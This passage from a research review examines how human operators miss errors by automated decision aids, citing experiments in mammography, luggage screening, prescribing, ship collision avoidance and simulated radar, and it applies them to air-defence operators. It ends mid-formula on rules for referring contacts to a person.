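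Expertise may weaken the effect. Lyu and colleagues gave their blood-cell task to 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. The professionals were right on about 80% of images, compared with 68% for the novices, and when they had feedback they shifted their criteria less than the novices did. They still shifted, though, and the shift was about as clear in those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year as in those who reviewed fewer than 500. Each of these groups had only nine people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they pooled.

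Novices and experts do not always respond to rare threats in the same way, though. In *Hip fracture or not?* (2023), experts became less willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more willing. Results from students may therefore not apply to professionals in some tasks.

The share of threats that professionals face is also hard to determine. Donnelly and colleagues point out that airport screeners look for liquids and other prohibited items as well as weapons, and that security systems insert fictitious weapons into the images to test screeners. One published study of working screeners set the rate of fictitious threats at 4%. Screeners therefore find something far more often than they encounter real bombs.

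Donnelly and colleagues think this makes the problem milder. It probably does when the common items resemble the rare ones, but it may not when they differ. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle, also a forbidden item, appeared in 44% of images and a gun in 1%. The frequent bottles did not reduce misses of the gun.

Other professionals see mostly positive cases because a machine or a colleague has already removed most of the others. Lyu and colleagues give the example of large hospitals, where an automated analyser screens blood samples, a technologist examines the ones it selects, and a pathologist then sees a set with an even higher share of abnormal samples. The pathologist's risk is closer to that of Trueblood's students when 90% of cases were positive, who raised too many false alarms. The same could happen to an air-defence officer who sees only the contacts that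 a filter has judged suspicious.

These professionals were all screening images, reading slides or driving, so the claim that air-defence and drone operators also show the prevalence effect is an inference from results in other kinds of work.

### Rare threats with an aid

In Kunar's experiments, volunteers with no medical training looked for cancers in mammograms while an aid drew a red box around suspicious areas. Cancers were rare, appearing in 100 of the 1,000 mammograms that volunteers saw in each condition. The aid boxed 60 of the cancers correctly, put the box in the wrong place on 20 and drew no box on the other 20. It also drew a box on 225 of the 900 healthy mammograms. Only 60 of its 305 boxes therefore contained a cancer, while 675 of the 695 mammograms without a box (97%) were healthy.

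Each experiment had 20 participants and compared ways of presenting the boxes. In the "automatic" condition, the boxes appeared together with the mammogram. In the first experiment's "interactive" condition, participants gave an answer and could then ask to see the aid's verdict, which they did on only 34% of trials. They missed more cancers than in the automatic condition (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In the second experiment's "confirm" condition, participants gave an answer, always saw the aid's verdict and then answered again. They missed 21% of the cancers, against 29% in the automatic condition, and false alarms did not reliably differ.

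Participants missed cancers least often when the aid put a box in the right place, more often when the box was in the wrong place, and most often when there was no box. In the second experiment, they missed only 6% of the cancers that automatic boxes marked correctly. The overall miss rate was 29%, so they must have missed about 40% or more of the cancers that the aid boxed wrongly or not at all.

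Showing the aid's verdict after participants gave a first answer (the confirm condition) had mixed effects. Participants missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, but the miss rate for correctly boxed cancers rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. The order made no reliable difference when the aid wrongly gave an all-clear by leaving a cancer unboxed.

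The improvement with misplaced boxes may also overstate how well participants did. Kunar asked them only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who accepted a box around healthy tissue was marked correct if there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. Participants took about half a second over their second answer, compared with 1.25 seconds over the first, and Kunar doubts that they were searching again. They more likely trusted the box and were right by luck. In a hospital, the patient would still be called back for more tests, but in air defence the equivalent error would be firing at the wrong aircraft.

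Kunar's two experiments had no condition without an aid and kept the share of cancers at 10%, so they cannot show by themselves that the aid or the rarity caused the misses. Earlier experiments help with both points. Kunar and colleagues found in 2017 that people missed more cancers when the aid boxed the wrong area or nothing at all than when they had no aid. Drew and colleagues, whose work Kunar describes, had people use an aid to search for a letter T among Ls, and varied how often a T appeared. Incorrect cues did more harm when the T was rare. This is some of the most direct evidence that the share of threats affects how much harm an aid's errors do, although searching for letters on a screen is very different from working in a cockpit or an operations room.

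People might ignore the rest of an image mainly because a box draws their eye, rather than because they trust the aid. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, therefore replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram. Across four experiments, 152 untrained volunteers each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid was right on 67% of the mammograms, flagging 20 of the 30 with cancer and 90 of the 270 without.

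Participants still followed the aid. Overall, they missed more cancers when the aid had not flagged the image, and they raised more false alarms when it had. In one of the four experiments, the message read "Cancer Likely" and appeared only on flagged images. Participants in that experiment missed more cancers when the image was flagged than when it was not, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

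In two experiments, the aid gave a message on every mammogram, explicitly clearing the images it did not flag. In the other two, it gave a message only when it flagged a possible cancer. Participants missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, and the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. When the aid misses a cancer, an explicit all-clear therefore seems more dangerous than no message. Participants missed the fewest cancers when the aid gave messages only for possible cancers and used the firm wording "Cancer Present". However, no group worked unaided, so the experiments cannot show whether even this version was better than no aid.

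### Time pressure and expected locations

Operators also have expectations about where threats will appear. In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. The same quarter of the image contained 70% of the weapons. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse. About half of them had ten seconds per bag and the rest had five. Everyone searched 120 bags with an aid and 120 without. Half the bags contained a weapon, so the experiment does not test rare threats.

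Participants who had ten seconds found weapons equally well in any location. Those who had five seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was outside the quarter where weapons usually appeared. Time pressure seems to have made people rely more on the usual location. A similar habit could hurt an air-defence crew if hostile aircraft nearly always come from one direction and one day come from another.

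The aid, which judged 85% of the bags correctly, slightly lowered participants' accuracy, from 88.3% without it to 86.3% with it. Almost all of the drop was on harmless bags, where accuracy fell from about 87% to 83%, because the aid made eight false alerts in every 60 bags and missed only one weapon. Participants also searched less of a harmless bag when they had the aid.

With ten seconds per bag, participants were better than the aid at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones (a d′ of 2.8 against 2.6). With five seconds, their d′ fell to 2.0, so they would have benefited from relying on the aid more. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that participants did so, and suggest that the time limit was milder than in earlier experiments where time pressure made people depend on an aid.

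### Which of the aid's errors get through

Taken together, these results suggest that rare threats make wrong all-clears harder to catch and common threats make false alerts harder to catch.

| The aid's error | When threats are rare | When threats are common | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong all-clear | Operators catch fewer | Operators catch more | Mostly unaided work, with support from the letter-search experiments that had an aid |
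| False alert | Operators catch more | Operators catch fewer | Unaided work only |

An operator who has received a wrong all-clear must find the threat alone. When threats are rare, the operator is likely to stop searching early and to want strong evidence before calling anything a threat. The all-clear is another reason to stop. All-clears are also usually right when threats are rare, so the operator will seldom have reason to regret trusting them.

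To correct a false alert, the operator has to do the opposite and decide that something suspicious is harmless. Trueblood's students were bad at this when 90% of the cells were blasts, even without false alerts. False alerts would probably make performance worse in such a setting, but this is an inference, because the experiments with aids described above used threat shares of 50% or less.

Even at a 10% share of threats, participants in Kunar's study and in Patterson and Kunar's raised more false alarms when the aid had wrongly flagged a healthy mammogram. The table compares shares, so it does not show that operators deal well with false alerts when threats are rare. A strict criterion offers some protection against false alerts, but an alert loosens it again.

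### Rare threats and rare aid errors

Threats can be rare even when the aid's errors are not, and vice versa. Suppose an aid errs at the same rate on threats and non-threats, and 10,000 contacts come in.

| Threat share | Aid's error rate | Wrong all-clears | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 500 | 500 |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 990 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 99 |

When threats and the aid's errors are both rare, as in the last row, an operator handling 100 contacts an hour would encounter one wrong all-clear in 100 hours of watch. In the row above, threats are just as rare, but the operator encounters a false alert about ten times an hour, which is a constant reminder that the aid makes mistakes.

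These two kinds of rarity are easy to confuse in experiments. Kunar's participants missed cancers most often when the aid had not drawn a box around them. One explanation is that cancers were rare. Another is that the aid was seldom wrong when it drew no box, since only one in every 35 mammograms without a box contained a cancer. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change how many cancers the aid missed while keeping the share of mammograms with cancer at 10%.

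An aid's errors may be harder to catch when they are rare. Operators may respond to them as they do to other rare targets, by demanding more evidence before disagreeing with the aid and by stopping their checks sooner. Operators' beliefs about the aid also seem to matter. Patterson and Kunar describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which people who were told to expect a less accurate aid searched more thoroughly and relied on it less. Dixon's students, whose aid often missed failures, also overlooked a much smaller fraction of its misses than Skitka's students did, although the two tasks are hard to compare.

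But Bartlett and McCarley's participants gave reliable aids too little weight, so rarer errors may make people more accepting of an aid but still less accepting than they should be.

The catch rate for very rare errors is hard to measure because a study produces so few of them. The aid in Rieger and colleagues' study missed one weapon in each block of 60 bags, near the end, after participants had had time to trust it. Each participant therefore met only two wrong all-clears, and all 45 together met 90. That may be enough to estimate an average, but two per person give almost no indication of whether a particular screener would catch the next one.

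## Hard judgements and recommendations that are costly to check

Even an operator with only one contact to deal with can miss a wrong recommendation, either because the evidence is too ambiguous to show that the aid is wrong or because the evidence is clear but slow to look up. In both cases the operator accepts the aid's label, so an observer can easily mistake one cause for the other.

### Why errors on hard cases are harder to catch

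The operator's sensitivity (d′) falls as a judgement gets harder. Suppose again that an aid is right about 90% of threats and 90% of non-threats, that half of 1,000 contacts are hostile, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. An ideal operator would then overrule the aid only when their own evidence favours the opposite answer by at least 9 to 1, however hard the contacts are to judge. Harder judgements produce such strong evidence less often, so even an ideal operator catches fewer of the aid's errors.

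| Operator's d′ | Right without the aid | Errors caught, out of 100 | Correct recommendations overruled, out of 900 | Net gain in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (easy) | 93% | 78 | 12 | 66 |
| 2 | 84% | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| 1 (hard) | 69% | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With a d′ of 1, the ideal operator accepts almost everything the aid recommends, because the aid is right 90% of the time and the operator alone would be right only 69% of the time. Real people rely on the aid less than the ideal operator does, as the participants in *Leaving money on the table* did on their hardest judgements.

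The table assumes that the aid is as accurate on hard contacts as on easy ones, which is doubtful. Suppose the aid is right on only 60% of the hardest contacts. An operator should then overrule it when the evidence against it is stronger than 1.5 to 1, and an ideal operator with a d′ of 1 would catch about 54% of its errors. An operator who still believed that the aid was right 90% of the time would catch about 4%. The effect of difficulty therefore depends heavily on whether the cases that are hard for the operator are also hard for the aid, and on whether the operator knows this.

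### When a check costs more than it is worth

An operator may be perfectly able to judge a contact and still decide not to look. A check is worth making when

V × [e × h − (1 − e) × f] > c.

Here V is how much better a right decision is than a wrong one, e is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, and c is the cost of checking it. An operator who checks overrules a wrong recommendation with probability h and a right one with probability f.

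If V is 100 points, a check on the contacts in the table is worth 6.6 points when d′ is 3, 3 points when it is 2 and about 0.1 points when it is 1. If each check takes away 5 points, checking is worthwhile only on the easiest contacts. Difficulty therefore makes checks less effective and also discourages checking.

A high checking cost can have the same result even when the judgement is easy. Suppose a second display always shows whether the aid is right, so that h is 1 and f is 0. Looking at it is worth 10 points if the aid is wrong 10% of the time, but only 1 point if the aid is wrong 1% of the time. If each look costs 5 points, the operator should never check the more accurate aid, and will miss all its errors despite being able to recognise every one. Similarly, Schuler and Yang's drone pilots increasingly ignored photographs that they could easily have read.

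In air defence, V may be so large that nearly any check seems worthwhile, but c can also be large because a real missile gets closer while the operator checks.

Few studies have directly tested how the effort of checking a recommendation affects whether people catch errors. The randomised labelling experiment with 2,784 people comes close, but it varied the effort of fixing an error rather than the effort of finding one.

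Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and rated how complex it was, in each task, to verify that the automation was right. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when verification was complex. Many researchers had believed that the bias arose only when people had several tasks to do at once.

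This is suggestive, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and few of the studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it. Diagnosis may also involve harder judgements than monitoring, so the review cannot fully separate the effect of the effort of checking a recommendation from that of the difficulty of the judgement.

### When the aid fails on the same cases as the operator

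A harder task may lead operators to rely more on the aid because they doubt themselves, or less because they see it making more mistakes. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested which effect was stronger.

In their second experiment, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship while another ship approached. Sixteen seconds into each trial, an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre, which they could not change afterwards. Their score depended on keeping the ships apart, staying close to the original course and following the rules of the road. A trial was hard when turning left and turning right would leave the ships at similar distances, which made it difficult to see which turn was better.

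The experimenters designed the aid to err more often on the harder trials. The figures below cover the 32 trials on which it recommended a turn.

| Difficulty | Trials | Aid's recommendations that were wrong | Recommendations that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to follow the aid more on hard trials, but students followed it less. The researchers think students learned from their scores that the aid did badly on these trials and so trusted it less. They think students may also have been overconfident in their own judgement. This is plausible, but the researchers measured trust only once, at the end of the session, so they cannot show that it fell on the hard trials in particular.

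Compliance also fell partly because the hard trials contained more wrong recommendations, and students followed 56.6% of wrong recommendations compared with 75.3% of right ones. If they had followed each kind at those rates at every level of difficulty, overall compliance would still have fallen by about eight points between the easy and hard trials, roughly half the actual fall.

In the second experiment, students rejected about 43% of the wrong recommendations and 25% of the right ones, so they were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. Students did worse in the first experiment, in which 72 of them used an aid that was wrong on only four of 32 turns. They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations and 72% of its right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Students may have done better in the second experiment because the aid's errors fell on recognisably hard cases, but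 the aid also made twice as many errors, which could have put them on their guard.

These figures are hard to apply to situations where following a wrong recommendation leads to disaster. A recommendation counted as wrong if it was not the best manoeuvre overall, so wrong recommendations were not necessarily dangerous. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong recommendations passed the other ship at a greater distance (about 56 to 58 pixels) than students who rejected them (about 21 pixels).

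The link between difficulty and the aid's errors is nevertheless one of the most realistic features of the experiment. Pharmer and colleagues point out that rough seas and imperfect sensor readings would mislead a real collision-avoidance system most often when two manoeuvres are almost equally good. Air defence should be similar, because a contact with an ambiguous course and no reply to the friend-or-foe query gives both the aid and the operator little information.

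An aid's overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, just as it didn't show that false alerts were clustered in the civilian air corridor. The ship aid was right on 75% of its turn recommendations, but on only 59% of the hard ones. Experiments that scatter an aid's errors at random may also overestimate how well operators would catch errors in practice, because some of those errors fall on easy cases, where they stand out.

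### Hard judgements with nothing to look up

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, studied difficulty in a task where checking took almost no effort. Students decided as quickly as possible whether a shape was more like a circle or an ellipse. Two of the four shapes were easy, and the two closest to the boundary were hard. On aided trials, an avatar above the shape suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82% of the time and another 50%, and students received feedback on their answers. The shape stayed in view throughout, so missed errors had little to do with the effort of finding the evidence.

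In the first experiment, 36 students completed three sessions of 400 trials, one with each avatar and one without an aid. Across both avatars, accuracy was eight percentage points lower after wrong suggestions than after right ones when the shapes were hard, and four points lower when they were easy. This fits the idea that an aid's errors are harder to catch when the judgement is harder.

Students were also much less accurate after the 82% avatar's wrong suggestions than after its right ones, but this difference was not reliable with the 50% avatar. They had apparently learned to discount the useless aid and rely on the good one, which made its mistakes more harmful.

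Zhang and colleagues may have understated this harm. They excluded four of the 36 students for scoring below 50% on hard shapes when the 82% avatar was wrong, reasoning that such students were not engaging with the task. But students who relied heavily on the avatar would also score this low, so the exclusion may have removed the students most harmed by its wrong advice.

In the second experiment, another 36 students saw the two avatars and the unaided trials in random order. Wrong suggestions again reduced accuracy on hard shapes, but this time they made no reliable difference on easy ones. Once Zhang and colleagues separated right suggestions from wrong ones, students' accuracy no longer differed reliably between the more reliable avatar and the less reliable one.

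Zhang and colleagues suggest that students could not form a stable expectation of each aid when the aids kept changing, so they focused on whether each suggestion looked right. If the same happens at work, an operator who receives labels from several systems may treat all the labels much alike, even when some systems are far more accurate than others. Using one aid for a whole session makes it easier to learn how much to trust it, but if the aid is usually right, this can also make people more likely to accept its errors.

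Unlike Pharmer and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not set their aids to err more often on the hard shapes. They cite earlier work in which errors on easy tasks were more noticeable and damaged trust more. Operators may therefore keep more trust in an aid that fails mainly on hard cases than in one that makes as many errors on easy cases. Pharmer's students did become warier on hard trials, but they received a score after every trial.

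### More to check, but no more errors

In their influential review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) listed task complexity, workload and time pressure among the factors that affect automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested task complexity in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* and found no effect.

The 120 participants, medical students in the last two years of their degree, prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The system had no aid for three patients and correctly warned of the unsafe medicine for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and raised an alert about a safe one. The students knew that the alerts could be wrong, and they could find the information needed to identify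 the errors in a standard drug reference inside the system.

Simple cases had three medicines and three other details, such as symptoms, allergies or test results. Complex cases had eight medicines and nine other details. In some of the simple cases, the experimenters also interrupted students while they read drug information and made them calculate a dose.

| Case | Missed the unsafe medicine, no aid | Missed it, aid silent | Rejected a safe medicine, no aid | Rejected it, false alert |
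|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

The aid's errors did great harm in every row, but neither complexity nor interruptions reliably changed how often students followed its wrong recommendations. If anything, they followed slightly fewer in the complex cases.

Lyell and colleagues explain the null result for complexity by noting that, without an aid, students missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines in both the simple and the complex cases. The longer lists therefore seem to have barely changed how hard it was to spot the danger. After an interruption, students had plenty of time to recover, and their half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen to remind them where they had stopped. The analysis of interruptions also left out students who never triggered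 one.

The longer lists in the complex cases also had a smaller share of threats. One medicine in eight was unsafe, compared with one in three in the simple cases. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of complexity from the prevalence effect.

Other studies that Lyell and colleagues discuss had mixed results. Bailey and Scerbo had people monitor a system for dangerous readings. The simpler version used gauges with marked danger zones, while the more complex version showed raw numbers, so people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. People performed worse with the raw numbers. The complex version made each check more laborious, whereas the longer prescription lists mainly added checks.

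In a later experiment, Goddard and colleagues had general practitioners choose what to prescribe before and after seeing advice. Harder cases lowered the doctors' accuracy without the aid, but difficulty did not affect how often they followed wrong advice. Because difficulty did lower accuracy, a weak manipulation like the one in the student experiment cannot explain this second null result. The result may instead arise because such experiments measure switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Fewer doctors start with a right answer on hard cases, so fewer can make that switch, even if those who do start with one are more easily swayed.

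### What the students checked

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, later examined the prescribing experiment's log of which drug references students had opened. They left out the interrupted cases.

Complexity did change how students checked. Among students who opened a reference, the share of time spent reading references fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. The typical simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the typical complex case 5 minutes 25 seconds, so these students spent roughly 55 seconds reading about three medicines in a simple case and 63 seconds reading about eight in a complex one. They seem to have been willing to spend a fairly fixed amount of time on checking, and to have spent less of it on each medicine when there were more to check.

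It is puzzling that this did not produce more errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simple cases may have been complex enough to trigger automation bias, so more complexity made little further difference. Students may also have saved time by skimming or skipping the references for less relevant medicines, since the log shows they were about as likely to open the reference for the medicine that mattered in complex cases as in simple ones.

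Students who did not open the relevant reference were more likely to accept a wrong all-clear or a false alert. Students were also less likely to look up the unsafe medicine when the aid was silent about it than when they had no aid. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not randomly assign students to check or not, so those who checked may have done better because they were more careful or knowledgeable.

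Students often made the wrong decision even after checking the reference. When the aid was wrong, 46% of the students who opened the reference for the unsafe medicine still prescribed it, compared with 35% when there was no aid. About 46% of those who opened the reference for a medicine with a false alert still rejected it, although the reference contradicted the alert. Some may have read too quickly, and others may have read the right passage without understanding it. Either way, reducing the time or effort needed to check would not by itself have prevented these errors.

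The same researchers tested whether mental effort explained the errors in an intermediate analysis, which the 2019 paper describes. The students found the complex cases more demanding, but those who missed the unsafe medicine reported or showed a lower cognitive load than those who caught it. There was no such difference for false alerts. This seems to contradict Lyell and Coiera's earlier review, which associated automation bias with high cognitive load.

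The contradiction is smaller if we separate the effort a task demands from the effort a person puts in. People may skip a check because it is demanding, and skipping it lowers their load. That would explain the low load among the students who made errors. Another possible explanation is that some students took the exercise less seriously.

### Identifying aircraft with advice that may be wrong

Soldiers might handle such advice better than students or the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were 25 or under and had attended university.

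Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants did five easier rounds and then five harder ones. They had ten or seven seconds to look at each aircraft, and features were partly or fully hidden.

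In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials on which the AI was right. Among only the trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it.

Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 91.7% of errors. Someone whose first answer already matched the wrong advice had no reason to switch but still ended up with the wrong answer. The researchers' estimate that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials has a similar problem, because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

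The cadets also found the task easier. They were right on 77% of the practice rounds, while the public were right on 52%, barely better than guessing. This could help explain why the public were more easily misled. However, the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and those scores did not reliably predict who followed wrong advice. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so difficulty may still have played a role. Military training may also have contributed, but the study cannot show that it did, particularly as the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

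The experiment cannot show whether harder rounds made errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of wrong advice because one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not confirm the advice. This is a sensible way to identify automation bias, since people can hardly be blamed for not using evidence they do not have. In a real operations room, though, operators are still supposed to catch wrong labels that they cannot verify.

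### Reconciling the results

| Experiment | What made the task harder | Were people worse without the aid? | Did the aid err more on hard cases? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues | Two turns were almost equally good | Not tested | Yes | People followed the aid less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shapes were closer to the boundary | Yes | No | Wrong suggestions did more harm |
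| Lyell and colleagues | There were more medicines and patient details | Hardly | No | No reliable change in errors followed |

The results of the ship and shape experiments conflict less than they appear to. Pharmer and colleagues measured how often people followed the aid overall, while Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse people did when it was wrong. People could trust an aid less on hard cases and still be worse at spotting its errors there. The ship experiment cannot show whether people spot errors less well on hard cases than on easy ones, because its aid made no errors on the easy cases.

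The prescribing experiment also differs in that a longer list gave students more to check without making the evidence about any one medicine more ambiguous. Students had no time limit, so they could have read every reference if they had been willing to. With a firm deadline, they might have missed many more errors on the same lists, but partly because they had too much to do.

An experiment to settle the matter would need to vary the difficulty of the judgement and the effort needed to check a recommendation separately, while keeping the share of threats constant. It would also need to measure how well people did without the aid, and report results for wrong recommendations separately at each level of difficulty. Some participants should have an aid that is equally accurate on easy and hard cases, and others one that is less accurate on hard cases.

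If the aid is equally accurate on every case, people should catch fewer of its errors as the judgement gets harder. If it is less accurate on hard cases and people can learn this from feedback, they should become more willing to overrule it on those cases, and the catch rate could stay steady or even rise. Operators who get little feedback could keep trusting an aid on hard cases because it did well on easy ones, even when it is little better than guessing.

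## Attention divided among too many tasks

Operators can miss errors that are easy to see and quick to check because they don't have time to check them. Suppose an air-defence operator has two minutes to check ten labelled contacts and needs 12 seconds to compare each label with the evidence on the screen. That is just enough time for all ten. If radio traffic takes up 40% of the operator's time, the operator can check only six. If five more contacts then arrive, the operator can still check only six of the 15.

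| Two minutes' work | Labels checked | Share of the aid's errors caught, if the operator recognises 80% of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 contacts | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| 10 contacts and radio traffic | 6 of 10 | 48% |
| 15 contacts and radio traffic | 6 of 15 | 32% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row of the table, and is assumed to check a random selection of contacts and accept the aid's label on the rest. An operator who can tell which labels are doubtful will do better than the table shows, and one who focuses on the wrong contacts will do worse.

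### How complacency builds up

Operators choose what to check, though the arithmetic treats that choice as random and their time as fixed. The best-known account of how they choose is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

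In their account, an operator has manual tasks to do while an automated system does another task. The manual tasks stop if the operator neglects them, while the automated one seems to continue without attention, so the operator shifts attention towards the manual tasks. How much attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Someone who thinks well of technology, has a lot to do and works with a reliable system is likely to shift more.

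An operator whose attention is divided among too many tasks looks at the raw evidence less often, or looks at it without taking it in. Usually nothing bad happens, because the automated aid is right, and the manual tasks go better than before. The operator comes to believe that checking is unnecessary and checks even less often. When the aid makes a mistake, the operator overlooks a problem that the aid has missed or acts on a wrong instruction. Discovering the mistake may make the operator more careful, but operators who get little feedback may never discover it.

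Schuler and Yang's drone pilots fit this description well, since they looked at the photographs less and less while their steering improved.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias also occurs in people with only one task. The two findings are compatible, because the claim about competing tasks concerns complacency, and a single task can contain many competing checks. The students in the prescribing experiment, for example, had only one task but had to divide their reading among up to eight medicines. However, almost any job can be split into parts that compete for attention, so if those parts count as competing tasks, it becomes hard to say what evidence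 would count against the claim.

### Watching for failures while flying

Some of the main evidence for the claim comes from an experiment published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993. Participants monitored an automated system for failures, either as their only task or alongside other tasks. When they had other tasks, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and participants missed them because they were busy with other tasks.

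May and colleagues found that people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, which suggests that a less reliable aid keeps people more alert. Even with low reliability, however, they detected fewer failures than people who monitored by hand.

Real systems fail much less often than most laboratory aids, so experiments with frequent failures may overstate how well operators would catch real ones. Bailey and Scerbo tried to come closer to real conditions in two studies, reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007) and in Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004). Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures.

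These studies found that people monitored raw numbers less well than gauges with marked danger zones. They also found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that people monitored highly reliable systems less well as they gained experience with them. Parasuraman and Manzey would expect this decline if operators learn from each uneventful session that checking is unnecessary. Trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, although this is only a correlation.

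One of the two studies also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Such a rare failure is closer to working life than one every few minutes, but the test provides little information about any individual participant.

All of Bailey and Scerbo's participants flew and monitored at the same time, so the studies cannot show how much of the poor monitoring came from having two jobs. The difficulty of a second job probably adds to that of complex displays, because an operator who takes longer to read each display can read fewer of them between course corrections.

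### Fifteen radar contacts in two minutes

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured how operators' accuracy changes as the number of objects they must classify rises. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and labelled each object hostile or non-hostile. Clicking on an object showed its speed, altitude, origin, weapons, response to an identification query and other details. Participants applied a decision tree to these details, answering a fixed series of questions that ends in a label. Even someone who followed the tree without error would correctly label only 87% of hostile objects and would wrongly label 4.6% of non-hostile ones as hostile.

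Each participant did 24 two-minute rounds, six each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. Early trials had shown that one object took 9 to 15 seconds, so most people would probably finish 6 objects but not 15. When time ran out, the computer labelled any remaining objects at random, with about an even chance of each label.

A very simple model described the results fairly well. It assumes that a person needs 12 seconds per object and follows the tree perfectly until time runs out after ten objects. The computer guesses the rest. The model implies the following rates.

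| Objects in two minutes | Objects the person labels | Hostile objects labelled hostile | Non-hostile objects labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 87% | 4.6% |
| 9 | 9 | 87% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 10 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 10 | 75% | 20% |

The measured rates were within ten percentage points of the model's. That is a loose fit, given that the model's true positive rate falls by only 12 points between the lightest load and the heaviest. The model is still useful because it shows how overload can resemble poor judgement. In the model, people judge every object they reach equally well, but d′ calculated from the table still falls from 2.8 with nine objects to about 1.5 with 15, entirely because of the objects they never reach. Anyone who looked only at d′ might conclude that pressure had made people worse at telling hostile objects from friendly ones.

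The measurements probably overstate how well the participants performed as a group. Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who completed less than 55% of the objects, which removed ten of the 28 participants. Some of the ten may not have been trying, but others may have been the ones the load overwhelmed most.

The experiment measured how accurately people label objects themselves under load. Participants never saw an aid's advice, so the results also do not show how many of an aid's errors operators catch. In a system that labels every contact, the objects that a busy operator does not reach would keep the aid's label instead of getting a random one. The aid's label would usually be better than a guess, but any errors among those labels would go uncorrected. Checking a label may also be quicker than working one out from scratch, in which case operators could get through more than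 ten objects. But if they check faster by skipping some of the questions, they will also recognise fewer errors.

### Choosing which contacts a person should see

Kaza and colleagues used their measurements to build a rule for choosing which contacts an operator should examine when there is time for only some of them. In their system, the automation examines every contact, labels some itself and refers the others to the operator, who makes a fresh decision without seeing the automation's evidence.

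Let p be the probability, according to the automation, that a contact is hostile. In the experiment, a false alarm cost 8 points, a miss cost 12 and a correct label cost nothing. If the automation decides alone, it picks the label with the lower expected cost, so its expected cost is the smaller of 8(1 − p) and 12p. If a person who has w contacts to label makes the decision, the expected cost is

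8(1 − p)F(w) + 12p[1 − H(w)],

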